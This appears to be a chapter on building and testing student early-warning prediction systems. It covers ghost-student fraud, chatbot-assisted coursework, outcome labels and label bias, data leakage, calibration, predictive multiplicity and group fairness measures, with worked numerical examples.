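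Deleting every inactive account would remove some real students and miss the fake ones that stay active. Burke and Willis (2026), in *Inside California community colleges’ persistent struggle to stamp out financial aid fraud*, report that some fraudsters complete a whole semester of courses to look legitimate and then steal aid the following term, so in the data they look like successful students who suddenly leave.

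### Coursework done by AI

Fraudsters can now use bots to do this coursework. A Maryland state audit found that Baltimore City Community College had awarded $264,000 in aid to 145 potentially fictitious students. Ford reports in *Baltimore City Community College gave financial aid to ‘ghost students’* that, according to the auditors, this kind of fraud often involves AI-powered bots that apply to many colleges, create accounts and submit fake assignments.

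Real students can use similar tools. A chatbot can answer quiz questions and write essays or forum posts. An AI agent that controls a web browser can also open the readings and complete and submit a quiz. The learning website records all of this as the student's own activity.

Correct answers are then weak evidence of what the student knows. Bayesian knowledge tracing raises its estimate of mastery after a correct answer because it assumes that students without the skill seldom guess correctly, only 20% of the time in the earlier example. If a student gives every question to a chatbot that is right 95% of the time, the chance of a correct answer without mastery rises to 0.95. The formula then gives 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.855), or 10%, the same estimate as before the answer. A tutoring program that still assumes 20% will soon treat the skill as mastered and move the student on.

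Chatbot use also makes timing data ambiguous. Pasting in an answer can make a student look fast, while reading a chatbot's explanation in another window leaves a long gap that could be mistaken for careful thought. An AI agent can also open every page, so clicks no longer show that anyone has seen the material. An essay's quality may reflect the chatbot's ability, so its mark may not show how well the student can write or argue unaided.

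A model trained on earlier cohorts becomes less accurate when the relationship between signals such as coursework marks and exam results changes, which is a form of drift. Suppose that 10% of students with high coursework marks used to fail the supervised final exam, but now 30 of every 100 such students rely on a chatbot for coursework, and half of those 30 fail. If the other 70 still fail at the old rate, 22 of the 100 fail (15 + 7). The model still predicts 10, so the system will miss many students who need help.

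Chatbots can also increase false alarms. If they push up the class average, a student who works without one and earns the same marks as last year's students will look weak by comparison. In a course without supervised assessment, both problems may go unnoticed, because AI will have helped to produce the coursework as well as the final grade used to test the model.

### What the available checks can establish

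Identity checks can catch fake students but not copied work. California's colleges use identity documents, software that looks for suspicious applications, and checks that a live person is present. The Chancellor's Office says that confirmed fraudulent applications halved in the first two weeks after it introduced document checks in 2024. However, the share of applications suspected of fraud was higher a year later. In San Diego, one suspect appeared on a video call with an identity card that matched their face, but staff noticed that the person's logins jumped between Nairobi and Virginia. Even a perfect identity check would not reveal someone copying work between their two accounts, or a verified student who hands the work to an agent.

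Timing and similarity tests check for copying by comparing when accounts submit work and how closely their answers match. They work best when several signs suggest copying. A shared internet connection alone proves little, since families and housemates also share one. Fast answers can come from students who already know the subject, or who worked through downloaded questions on paper and typed in the answers later. Alexandron and colleagues examined four people suspected of harvesting between 1% and 5% of their correct answers and found that one was innocent, so they raised the threshold to 5%. Essays submitted from a single account offer less to compare, so a judgement that a text "looks like AI" is weak evidence by itself.

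Even a fairly accurate test for cheating can flag many honest students if cheating is uncommon. Suppose 50 of 1,000 students cheat, and a test catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of honest students. It flags 40 cheats and 19 honest students, so about a third of the flagged students are innocent. If the error rate is 6% instead of 2% for honest students who share an internet connection, they will be overrepresented among those wrongly flagged. An institution should therefore measure how often honest students are flagged in each group, by checking a random sample of flagged students by hand.

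A wrongly suspected student can lose a place, receive aid late or be accused of cheating. But if colleges do nothing, fake students take places that real students need. San Diego's colleges ask for identification only from applicants they have marked as suspicious, who must then prove who they are in person or by video. A requirement for all students was delayed partly because it is harder to verify people under 18. Some fraudsters exploit exemptions by claiming to be underage or homeless. The scope of the California State Auditor's *California Community Colleges* audit includes whether the state's tools could shut out legitimate students and how such students can prove their identity.

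An institution can use a supervised anchor assessment to check whether students are doing their own work without having to catch individuals cheating. All students take a short test in person, without outside help, and the institution compares the results with their unsupervised work. If the correlation between homework and test marks was 0.6 in earlier years and is now 0.3, homework has become a weaker guide to what students can do alone. One student's low test mark is much weaker evidence, since illness or nerves could explain it. The test also gives the model at least one result that students produced without a chatbot.

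Course design can also reduce copying. In the physics course, people harvested 4.1% of correct answers to questions with random numbers, compared with 6.1% for other questions. Hiding the solutions until after the deadline also seemed to help. The figure was 3.4% in the midterm exam, where the solutions were hidden, and 6.4% in the final exam, where staff had left them visible by mistake. However, hiding solutions also makes honest students wait for feedback.

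Finally, analysts can run the same analysis three times, with all records, without the strongest suspects, and without anyone under suspicion. Uncertainty about individual suspects matters less if the conclusions hold in all three versions. If the conclusions change, as they did in the first replication, analysts should report every version.

The training data for an early warning system should exclude fake students but keep real students who copy. In the physics course, 84 of the 1,079 active learners who did not earn a certificate were also using harvester accounts. On average they had copied about half of their correct answers, and as a group they did less and less as the course went on. Deleting their records would make the data look cleaner but would remove students the system is supposed to find.

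## Choosing and labelling the outcome to predict

Even when the records show real students doing their own work, someone has to choose the outcome the model should predict. The model learns from a label, the recorded outcome for each past student, and the usual accuracy measures compare its predictions with that same label. It can therefore score well on these measures while predicting the wrong outcome. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) cites a health care example in which predicted medical costs stood in for patients' needs. White patients spend more on average than equally sick Black patients, so even accurate cost predictions understate the needs of Black patients.

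### One student under five labels

Dana, a hypothetical student, gets a D in statistics in her first term at a two-year college while working nights to pay her rent. After two years she transfers to a university without a diploma from the college, and she earns a degree at the university three years later.

| Label | Does Dana count as at risk? |
|---|---|
| Fails the course | No, because a D earns credit |
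| Gets a grade below C | Yes |
| Leaves the institution | Yes, because she transfers |
| Does not graduate within six years | Yes if only the college's own awards count, no if the university degree counts |
| Needs help | Probably, in her first term, but no record says so |

Bird, Castleman and Song (2023), in *Are Algorithms Biased in Education?*, built two models for Virginia's community colleges that would both have counted Dana as a failure. The first predicts whether a student will finish a course with an A, B or C. A D counts the same as an F or a withdrawal because some programmes don't accept a D and other colleges usually won't give transfer credit for one. The second predicts whether a student will earn a credential from the Virginia system within six years. The first label counts 24% of course enrolments as failures, and the second counts 66% of students as failures.

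Accuracy doesn't show which label to choose. *Predicting Early Dropout* (Karimi-Haghighi, Hernández-Leo and colleagues, 2021) tested two labels on the same 667 computer engineering students. The first was dropout, meaning that a student did not return for a second year, and it applied to 286 students (43%). The second also included underperformance, meaning that a student failed at least four first-year subjects, which added 62 students and brought the total to 52%. The AUC was 0.77 for dropout alone and 0.78 for the broader label, but comparisons between groups changed much more. Dropout was 46% under an old study plan and 35% under a new one, which makes the new plan look clearly better, but with underperformance included the figures were 53% and 50%.

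### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

A school knows a course grade within months but has to wait years for outcomes such as on-time graduation, which Wisconsin's early warning system predicts. Bird and colleagues trained their degree model on students who entered between 2007 and 2012, tested it on the next year's entrants, and designed it for students enrolled in 2019. Changes in between, such as in admissions or teaching, could make the model less accurate.

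Past students also have longer records than current students. A model trained on six years of grades is little use for someone in their first term. Bird and colleagues therefore cut each past student's record short at random, so that the lengths matched those of students enrolled in 2019.

A label that is available sooner is less certain. *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) defines a dropout as someone without a degree who has taken no courses for at least four consecutive terms. Waiting only one term would provide the label sooner but would count students who were taking a break as dropouts.

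Some students have no final outcome when the data end. In *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026), 3,531 of 16,868 students (20.9%) were still enrolled after three years. The analysis counted them as non-dropouts, although some would probably drop out later. *When Administrative Networks Fail* (2025) also gives graduates and students who are still enrolled the same label. This is reasonable for predicting who leaves within a fixed period, but the non-dropout label then doesn't mean that a student succeeded.

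Survival analysis, a method from medical statistics, can include students whose outcome is not yet known without labelling them as dropouts or non-dropouts. It treats them as censored, meaning that they had not left when their records stopped. Suppose 100 students enrol and 10 leave in the first year. Of the 90 who stay, 40 enrolled so recently that their records stop there. The college follows the other 50 for a second year, and 5 of them leave. Counting the other 85 students as non-dropouts gives a dropout rate of 15%. Survival analysis instead estimates the risk as 10% in each year, so the chance of leaving within two years is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. This assumes that the 40 recent students will behave like the 50 before them. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) uses this approach to predict when students will withdraw as well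 as whether they will.

A college also has to decide how to label students who transfer and graduate elsewhere. Bird and colleagues had national records of enrolments and degrees at other institutions, but their degree label counted only Virginia's own credentials. That label suits a college that wants students to finish there, but a college that cares whether they get a degree anywhere should use the national records in the label too.

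Past help can also distort the label. Suppose half of a group of students would fail without tutoring, but only 20% fail with it. A model trained on the tutored students' results will give similar students a 20% risk of failing. If a college then stops tutoring those students because their risk looks low, half will fail. Analysts can look for this problem later if the college records who received which help. McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, studied data from an Ontario college that had long run support programmes but could not supply such records.

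### Risk, need and benefit

Early warning systems usually direct help to the students most likely to leave or fail. McConvey and colleagues cite the objection that the likelihood of dropping out is not a reliable guide to who needs help. One reason is that the "unsuccessful" label in their Ontario college data combines students who ran out of money, chose the wrong programme, transferred elsewhere or failed academically. A tutor can't do much for students who ran out of money, and those who transferred may need no help. Students who will eventually graduate can also need help. McConvey and colleagues describe a composite case of an international student struggling in his third language, whom the model scores as safe because earlier international students usually finished.

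A student in serious difficulty may still gain nothing from the particular help on offer, so need is also different from benefit. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) tested this in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, using reminders to renew financial aid applications. In 2017, about half of 25,167 students at three New York community colleges were randomly assigned to receive extra texts and emails. The reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline by 6.4 percentage points, from 37%.

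The researchers then estimated the effect if the colleges could remind only half of the students. Choosing that half at random would be expected to produce half of the gain, while choosing the students least likely to apply would have produced less than a third. The best rule, which prioritized students with a moderate chance of applying, would have produced about 75%. Text messages seem to work best on people who are already close to acting.

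These results show that sending help to the students at highest risk can be worse than choosing students at random. But they concern a light reminder and a form, so they don't show that high-risk students gain little from tutoring or emergency grants. Only trials can show whether flagging students leads to help that works.

One argument for predicting risk is that schools need a target they can measure. Athey and colleagues note that a risk model needs only historical data, whereas estimating who would benefit from an intervention usually takes an experiment. Even with a large sample, their estimates of how much different kinds of student benefited were noisy. Need is even harder to measure, because somebody has to judge it, and those judgements may be inconsistent or biased. If a model predicts a recorded outcome such as withdrawal, others can at least count its errors.

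This is a good reason to use risk to decide whose situation to look at first, but a much weaker reason to use risk alone to decide who gets help. A college can predict withdrawal, have an adviser ask each flagged student what is wrong, and give students without a flag another way to get help.

### Labels that people supply

Some outcomes, such as boredom or off-task behaviour, have to be labelled by human judgement. Observers watch students and code what they see, and a detector learns to reproduce those codes from the log data. To check the codes, researchers have two people judge the same moments independently.

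| | B: off task | B: on task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: off task | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| A: on task | 50 | 800 | 850 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The two observers agree on 900 of the 1,000 moments, or 90%. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because both say "on task" most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *c* is the agreement expected if each observer had used each code as often as they did, but at random. Here *c* is (0.15 × 0.15) + (0.85 × 0.85), or 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

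*Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) reports that BROMP, a widely used protocol for classroom observation, requires trainees to reach a kappa of 0.6 with a certified trainer before they can collect data. By one common convention, 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement. A high kappa is harder to reach when the behaviour is rare. For example, two observers might both code boredom in 20 of 1,000 moments, and each might also code it in 40 moments when the other doesn't. They would agree 92% of the time, but kappa would be only 0.29.

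Disagreement between observers limits how accurate a detector can appear. If the observers in the off-task example make mistakes independently and at the same rate, whatever the student is doing, the table implies that each is wrong about 5% of the time and that students were really off task in about 109 moments. Observer A caught 103 of these and wrongly added 47 others. Judged against A's codes, a perfect detector would have an accuracy of 95%. But it would match only 103 of A's 150 off-task codes, so its recall would be 69% even though it missed no off-task behaviour.

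Loukina, Madnani and colleagues (2020), in *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems*, found the same problem when they simulated 10,000 test answers with known true scores. They compared the same set of automated scores with different pairs of human raters. The correlation between the automated scores and the raters' average was 0.69 when the raters agreed poorly and 0.86 when they agreed well. Two published accuracy figures may therefore differ only because one research team had more consistent raters. Averaging the scores of more raters brings the measured accuracy closer to the system's true accuracy, if the raters' errors are random.

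Adding raters doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. Thomas and colleagues give the example of observers who define engagement as raising a hand. They could agree almost perfectly and all overlook a quiet student who is following closely. Agreement reached through discussion can also mislead. An earlier paper, *Beyond Agreement* (Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger, 2025), describes experts judging whether texts were factually consistent. Their kappa, in a version for several raters, rose from 0.49 to 0.85 after they discussed their disagreements. The discussion may well have improved the labels, but the second figure no longer measures independent agreement, so researchers should report both figures.

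Language models now do some of this coding. According to *Modernizing Ground Truth*, when models from 2025 coded tutors' moves in conversations, their agreement with human experts reached kappas of only 0.38 to 0.58. Using one model to label the data and another to check the labels is risky because both may make the same errors.

### When the labels are biased

Label bias arises when the recorded outcome is wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) describes a simple version, in which some members of one group who deserve a positive label receive a negative one. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 students, and 80 in each group do work that deserves to pass. Graders mark group A correctly but fail a quarter of the deserving students in group B. The records then show 20 failures in group A and 40 in group B.

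A model that reproduces these records perfectly has 100% precision and recall in both groups, so it passes every test of accuracy and every comparison of errors between groups. Yet half of the students it flags in group B did passing work. Disciplinary records can create the same problem if staff write up one group for behaviour that they overlook in another.

Isley and colleagues tested the effect of biased labels using 1,112 real applications to a master's programme in public policy. They treated the admissions officers' scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, as correct and then added bias, raising men's scores and lowering women's by an average of up to 2.5 points each. Models trained on the altered scores were not given applicants' recorded gender but could infer it from the application text. With the largest bias, almost no women remained in the top 20%. Even with names, pronouns and similar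 cues hidden, a model could still tell men from women with an AUC of 0.81. The models that best matched the biased scores were worse at predicting the original ones, so measured accuracy would have been a misleading way to choose between models.

*From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) summarises an experiment in which Warr gave ChatGPT 3.5 identical pieces of student writing with different descriptions of the student. The scores varied subtly with the student's race, social class and educational background. The model is now old, and the experiment did not test teachers. But marks from an AI grader can be entered in the gradebook and later used as labels for a predictive model.

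### What to check when no unbiased label exists

Warr's method also works on human graders. A school can give teachers the same essay under different, randomly chosen names and compare the marks. It can also test a prediction model by changing only the cues to a student's group, but a difference in the predictions may not mean that the scores used to train the model were biased. In the admissions study, a model trained on the original scores slightly favoured women, although the scores showed no clear bias. After allowing for 396 measures that admissions staff considered relevant, men scored 0.17 points higher than women, a difference small enough to be chance. The model had apparently used gender as a stand-in for qualifications missing from its input data.

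Limiting a model to such relevant measures nearly removed the gender bias in its predictions, but limiting it this way can't correct a bias towards one of those measures. When the researchers rewarded applicants with degrees in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, the restricted model learned to reward those degrees too.

A second measure of the same learning can also help, such as an exam that outside markers grade without seeing students' names. If two groups of students have the same exam results but different course grades, the grades need investigating. The gap doesn't prove that the teachers are at fault, because the exam may have biases of its own.

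Schools can also recalculate the label under another reasonable rule and see whose result changes. *Relative impacts of different grade-scales on student success in introductory physics* (2019) reports that women, students from underrepresented minorities and those whose parents had not been to college were more likely to leave exam problems blank, and that weaker understanding did not easily explain this. Suppose a student scores 80% on each of two problems and 0% on a third, which they left blank. The average is 53%, usually a fail in the United States. On a four-point scale where 80% is a B, worth 3 points, the same answers average 2 points, a C. If changing the scale mostly turns fails into passes for one group, an early warning system trained on the original grades is partly predicting who leaves blanks.

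## Testing how accurate the predictions are

Once a college has chosen a label, it can test how well a model predicts that label for new students. Accuracy on the records used to build the model does not show this, because a flexible model can memorise them. Analysts therefore split past records into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they hold back. If they split the records carelessly, a model that is no better than guessing can get a near-perfect score.

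### A test that copies real use

Suppose a college wants a list of at-risk students on day 21 of the autumn term in 2027. A fair test sets the model the same job in a year whose results the college already knows:

1. Fix the date of the prediction, here day 21.
2. Keep only the students who were still enrolled on that date.
3. Delete every record made after that date, and only then calculate measures such as total clicks.
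4. Train the model on earlier cohorts, such as those of 2024 and 2025.
5. Test it on a later cohort, such as that of 2026, with no student in both sets.
6. Apply a simple rule to the same test students, such as flagging those with the lowest previous grades.

The first five steps are close to a checklist in *Time-Consistent Prediction in Higher Education* (2026), a Hungarian study of how to test dropout models. Few researchers follow all five steps. Of the eight recent dropout studies the paper reviews, five clearly fixed a prediction date, two clearly defined which students were still at risk on that date, and none fully met the paper's standard for splitting the data.

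Lê, Abel and Laforge (2026) explain in *When Can We Trust Early Warnings?* that the order of work in the third step matters. If an analyst adds up each student's clicks over the whole course and then filters by date, the totals still include clicks made after the cut-off. To guard against this, the researchers' software checks the date of the latest record used in each group of measures and stops if it falls after the cut-off.

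When an outcome takes years to observe, the training and test cohorts need to be further apart. Esbenshade, Vitale and Baker (2024), in *Non-Overlapping Leave Future Out Validation (NOLFO)*, used ninth-grade records to predict whether American students would finish high school. Graduation comes about four years after ninth grade, so the most recent ninth-graders a model could learn from in 2023 were those of 2019. A fair test reproduces this delay, for example by training on the ninth-graders of 2015 and testing on those of 2019. Testing on the ninth-graders of 2016 would be unrealistic, because nobody knew in 2016 whether the 2015 class would graduate. With the full gap in place, the three best types of model had AUCs between 0.8 and 0.9.

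Comparing the model with the simple rule in the last step shows what the model adds. Suppose an early warning system flags 250 students, of whom 150 fail, and the 250 students with the lowest previous grades include 140 who fail. The system has found ten more failing students than previous grades alone would have, and the college can decide whether that justifies the cost.

This comparison is especially useful in small courses because, with 40 students and 60 measures, some measures will match the results by chance. Bognár, Fauszt and Nagy (2021) warned in *Analysis of Conditions for Reliable Predictions by Moodle Machine Learning Models* that using Moodle's built-in models as black boxes risks unreliable predictions and false alarms.

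### How leakage inflates scores

Leakage occurs when a model uses information that it would not have in practice, either from the future or from the test set. This often makes test scores too optimistic (*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, 2026).

Suppose a model is meant to make predictions in week 1, but its inputs include the number of assignments each student submitted over the whole course. If a student withdrew in week 4 after submitting one of six assignments, the low count reveals the withdrawal. The model would make very accurate predictions for past students but poor ones for current students, who haven't submitted anything yet.

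Lê and colleagues measured this effect in public data on 32,593 Open University enrolments. Their best model had an AUC of 0.715 when it used only records up to day 7. The AUC rose to 0.962 when they deliberately added later assessment records, and to 0.967 when they added all later records.

Leakage also occurs when a file has several rows for each student, such as one per semester, and the analyst splits the rows at random. A student's first semester may go into the training set and the third into the test set. Even without names and student numbers, the model can then match the two rows through fixed details, such as home town, and repeat the outcome it learned.

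*Time-Consistent Prediction in Higher Education* demonstrates the problem with 1,851 students. The models used only fixed background details, so later semesters added no new information about a student. Yet when rows were split at random between training and test data, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, reached an AUC of 1.000 by the sixth semester. Keeping each student's rows in the same set lowered the four models' AUCs by 0.111 to 0.540. Since no AUC can exceed 1, the model with the largest drop then scored at most 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

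The leak can also inflate the scores of simpler methods. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, gained little from the leak when the data gave place of residence as one of two categories. When the data gave full town names, the method's AUC was 0.812 under the random split and 0.556 under the correct one.

In knowledge tracing, a question that involves several skills can be repeated over several rows of data, and the student's result can then leak from one row to another. *pyKT* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) recommends predicting all the skills in a question at once, without revealing the result for any of them, and then combining these predictions into one for the question. Some earlier researchers instead predicted one row at a time. Such differences in testing help explain why published AUCs for deep knowledge tracing on the same ASSISTments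 data ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

Leakage during training can also make a model worse. In *KTbench*, Badran and Preisach (2024) duplicated every skill in the ASSISTments data, which added rows but no information. Under a fair test, the AUC of AKT, a neural network, fell from 0.737 to 0.646 because it had learned to rely on answers it could not see in the test. When they hid the result on all but the last row of each question during training, the AUC was 0.754 without the duplicates and 0.757 with them.

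An AUC above 0.95 in the first week of a course should prompt a search for leaks, but the score can still look plausible if the leak is small. Checking when the college would have known each input is more dependable.

### Why a high AUC is not enough

A tutor can't work out how many flagged students are really at risk, even from a fairly measured AUC, because that depends on the base rate. The table compares the earlier example, where 20% of students fail, with a larger college where 5% fail but the system has the same recall and false alarm rate.

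| | Base rate 20% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Students who fail | 200 | 200 |
| Failing students flagged (75%) | 150 | 150 |
| Students who succeed | 800 | 3,800 |
| False alarms (12.5%) | 100 | 475 |
| Precision | 150 / 250 = 60% | 150 / 625 = 24% |

The AUC can be identical in both colleges because it doesn't depend on how many students fail. But in the second college, about three in four flags are false alarms. Low base rates are common in schools. In the districts that Esbenshade and colleagues studied, 90.4% of students graduated, so the same system would have a precision of about 39% there.

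The AUC does not measure calibration either. To check calibration, an analyst can sort the test students into groups with similar predicted risks and compare each group's average predicted risk with the share who failed.

| Average predicted risk | Students | Failed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 40% | 100 | 25 | 25% |
| 70% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

A calibration plot shows these figures as points, with predicted risk along the bottom and the observed rate up the side. Perfect predictions would lie on the diagonal, as the 10% group does. The 40% group lies below it because the model overstated these students' risk, and the 70% group lies above it because the model understated theirs. The groups need to be fairly large, because one extra failure in a group of ten moves the point by ten percentage points.

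The Brier score measures the error in predicted probabilities as one number. For each student, the analyst takes the difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for failing, 0 for succeeding) and squares it. The score is the average of these squares, so 0 is perfect. If a model gives a risk of 0.9 to a student who fails, and risks of 0.4 and 0.2 to two who succeed, the squares are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.04, and the Brier score is 0.07. Squaring gives confident errors more weight. A risk of 0.9 for a student who succeeds adds 0.81 to the sum of the squares, while a risk of 0.6 adds 0.36.

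Brier scores from places with different base rates are not directly comparable. Giving every student the base rate *b* as their risk produces a score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is 0.16 when 20% fail and about 0.05 when 5% fail. A model that scores 0.06 is therefore very good when 20% fail, but worse than giving every student the base rate when 5% fail.

### What an earlier prediction costs

Predictions improve as a term goes on, but less time is left to help students. Lê and colleagues trained a separate model for each week, using only the records available by that week.

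| Day of the course | AUC of the best model | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.715 | 0.213 |
| 21 | 0.785 | 0.188 |
| 35 | 0.821 | 0.172 |
| 56 | 0.860 | 0.151 |

On day 7, the model gave the higher risk to the wrong student in more than a quarter of pairs, compared with about one in seven on day 56. Just under 53% of these enrolments ended in failure or withdrawal, so predicting that risk for everyone would produce a Brier score of 0.249. The day 7 model's score was 14% lower than this, and the day 56 model's was 39% lower.

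The largest weekly gain came between days 14 and 21, when the AUC rose from 0.740 to 0.785. The early models relied mainly on clicks, and the later ones on marks. A college could send many students a friendly message in week 1, since this does little harm if the prediction is wrong, and wait for better predictions before assigning scarce tutors.

The later figures may be somewhat too high. Lê and colleagues treated a mark as known on the day the student submitted the work, although marking takes time, and they do not describe removing students who had withdrawn by each date. They also split enrolments at random instead of testing on a later cohort.

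High accuracy late in a course can be almost meaningless. In the Java course that Moreno-Marcos and colleagues studied, the AUC for predicting dropout reached about 0.80 in week 3 or 4, depending on the inputs, and 0.991 in week 7. But they defined dropouts as students who skipped the last one or two exams and did not pass, so by week 7 the records largely showed who had dropped out.

### When equally accurate models disagree

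Two models can be equally accurate overall and still flag different students. In *Bringing Transparency to Predictive Analytics* (2021), Bird, Castleman and colleagues compared six ways of predicting who would earn a credential within six years of entering a Virginia community college. They give the main figures in Education Next's *Big Data on Campus*. The data covered 331,254 students, of whom 34% earned a credential at a community college or a four-year institution.

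The six AUCs were similar. Linear regression, one of the simplest methods, scored 0.88, and XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.90. At a college with 33,000 students, XGBoost would make 681 more correct predictions than linear regression, raising accuracy from 82% to 84%. Preparing the data made a larger difference. Linear regression's AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.81 when the researchers shortened past students' records to match those of current students, and to 0.88 when they added more detailed measures, such as grades for each term.

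Yet XGBoost gave a high-risk rating to only 60% of the students whom linear regression rated as high risk. Similar methods agreed more often. Logistic regression's riskiest tenth of students included 86% of those in linear regression's riskiest tenth. But a neural network put half of the students in a random forest's riskiest tenth into a different tenth.

If two models each flag 1,000 students and agree on 600, then 800 students are on only one model's list, and whether they get help depends on which software the college bought.

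Two models can both be accurate for groups of students and still give the same student different risk scores. Suppose a part-time student has good grades, and that 15% of students with similar grades leave, compared with 45% of part-time students. A model that relies mainly on grades will put this student's risk near 15%, and one that relies mainly on part-time status will put it near 45%. A risk score is therefore an estimate for students with similar records, and the choice of model determines which records count as similar.

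Researchers call this disagreement predictive multiplicity and a set of about equally good models a Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses contradict one another. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines the set as all models whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. The right margin depends on the use. *Rashomon Capacity* (2022) warns that an arbitrary choice within the set could restrict a student's educational opportunities without good reason. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) notes that a person harmed by one model's prediction can fairly object that an equally accurate model would have led to a different decision.

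A college can train ten models of similar accuracy and count how many flag each student. If nine do, the flag doesn't depend much on the choice of model. If only five do, an adviser should look at the student's circumstances before drawing any conclusion.

### Confident errors

Models can agree and still be wrong about students whose circumstances are missing from the data, such as the Open University student who worked offline. Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023) studied "unknown unknowns", students for whom a model makes a confident but wrong prediction, in *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*. They counted a prediction as confident if the predicted risk of failing was at most 25% or at least 75%.

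Researchers tested a random forest and a neural network on three open online courses and three university courses in which students prepared online before class. The two models were often about equally accurate, but in the university courses the neural network made more confident errors, while the random forest gave more students a risk near 50%. Confident errors were rarer in the online courses, but even 2% of the 15,394 students in one course is more than 300 people. About half of the errors were false alarms, and in the other half the models missed students who were at risk.

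Some confident errors are unavoidable. If a model gives 200 students a 90% risk of failing, about 20 of them should succeed. If 60 succeed, the model is overconfident, and a calibration plot will show it. Galici and colleagues counted the expected errors and the excess together, so their counts don't show how overconfident the models were.

Predicting which students a model will misjudge is difficult. In the university courses, confident but wrong predictions were linked to actions such as frequently replaying or pausing videos, which can mean either careful study or confusion. But the recorded behaviour explained only a modest part of these errors, and gender and place of origin did not help explain them.

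Galici and colleagues also asked 112 education researchers about a display that would warn teachers when a confident prediction was likely to be wrong. About 77% disagreed that such warnings would make them less confident in using the predictions. This is a reason for caution, because if the system misses many errors, teachers could place too much trust in predictions that carry no warning.

### Tests in other courses and institutions

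A model that works for new students on the same course may fail elsewhere. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics*, for example, used Open University data in which all seven modules appeared in both the training and test sets. The paper says its results may not carry over to other institutions.

*Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) tested whether models built in one course work in others, using three theoretical computer science courses at two universities. A random forest was the most accurate on the data used to build it. Elastic net, a form of regression that limits the influence of weak predictors, generalized better to other courses. Accuracy and calibration both declined when models were applied at another institution with a different base rate. The courses had only 104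 to 148 students each, so the ranking of the methods could differ elsewhere.

A model's probabilities reflect the base rate in its training data, so its calibration suffers at a college where the base rate differs. If 40% of students failed where the model was trained and 20% fail at the new college, the predicted risks will tend to be too high, even if the model still ranks students well. The new college can correct this by comparing predicted and observed failure rates among its own past students and adjusting the probabilities to match.

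Colleges with few records may be able to use models trained at other institutions. *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction* (2026) describes an earlier study of four American universities by Gardner and colleagues, with between 1,000 and 30,000 students in the data. Averaging the predictions of several universities' models worked as well as training a model locally. Four universities are too few to show that this will work in general.

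A college adopting an outside model can test it on a recent cohort before anyone acts on its flags, using only the records available on the planned prediction date and comparing the predictions with what happened. It should report the results separately for each campus and student group, because the average can be good even when the model performs poorly for one of them. When Esbenshade and colleagues looked at four large school districts separately, AUCs started between 0.8 and 0.9 in three of them, but in the fourth they fell quickly, even during the years that supplied the training data.

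## Measuring differences in error between groups of students

Group bias is a difference in a model's errors between groups of students. To measure it, an auditor must first choose which errors to compare, because a model can treat two groups equally by one measure and very unequally by another. The auditor must then estimate how much of the difference could be due to chance, which is hard when a group has only a few dozen students.

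### Five measures of fairness

For each group, let *c* be the number of failing students the system flagged, *m* the number of failing students it missed, *f* the number of false alarms and *r* the number of students who succeeded without a flag. A system meets a measure if the quantity in the middle column is the same for every group.

| Measure | Quantity to compare | Question about students |
|---|---|---|
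| Statistical parity | (*c* + *f*) / (*c* + *m* + *f* + *r*), the share flagged | Does the system flag the same share of women and men? |
| Equal opportunity | *c* / (*c* + *m*), recall | Of the students who will fail, does it flag the same share of women and men? |
| Equalized odds | Recall, and also *f* / (*f* + *r*), the false alarm rate | Does it also wrongly flag the same share of the women and men who will succeed? |
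| Equal precision | *c* / (*c* + *f*) | Are flagged women as likely to fail as flagged men? |
| Calibration within groups | Failures / students at each risk score, which should equal the score | If the score is 40%, do 40% of the women and 40% of the men fail? |

The terms "equal opportunity" and "equalized odds" come from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016). In that paper, equal opportunity compares groups among people with the better outcome, such as borrowers who would repay a loan, because those people have a claim to the loan. An early warning system offers help, and the students with a claim to it are those who would otherwise fail, so equal opportunity means equal recall across groups. If a flag leads a college to reject an applicant, the applicants with a claim to a place are those who would have succeeded, so equal opportunity means equal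 false alarm rates.

Hardt and colleagues have two objections to statistical parity. A system can satisfy it by picking the right people in one group and the wrong people in another, as long as the percentages match. And if two groups really do fail at different rates, a system that predicts every result correctly will not satisfy it. Kizilcec and Lee (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education*, treat statistical parity as a desirable long-term goal, since it would hold if men and women stayed in college at equal rates, but point out that it ignores who actually drops out.

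Equal precision is also a weak guarantee of fairness. In an example adapted from Kizilcec and Lee, 25 of 100 men and 40 of 80 women will drop out. A system that flags all 100 men and only eight women, two of whom drop out, has a precision of 25% for both groups, but it misses 38 of the 40 women who needed help.

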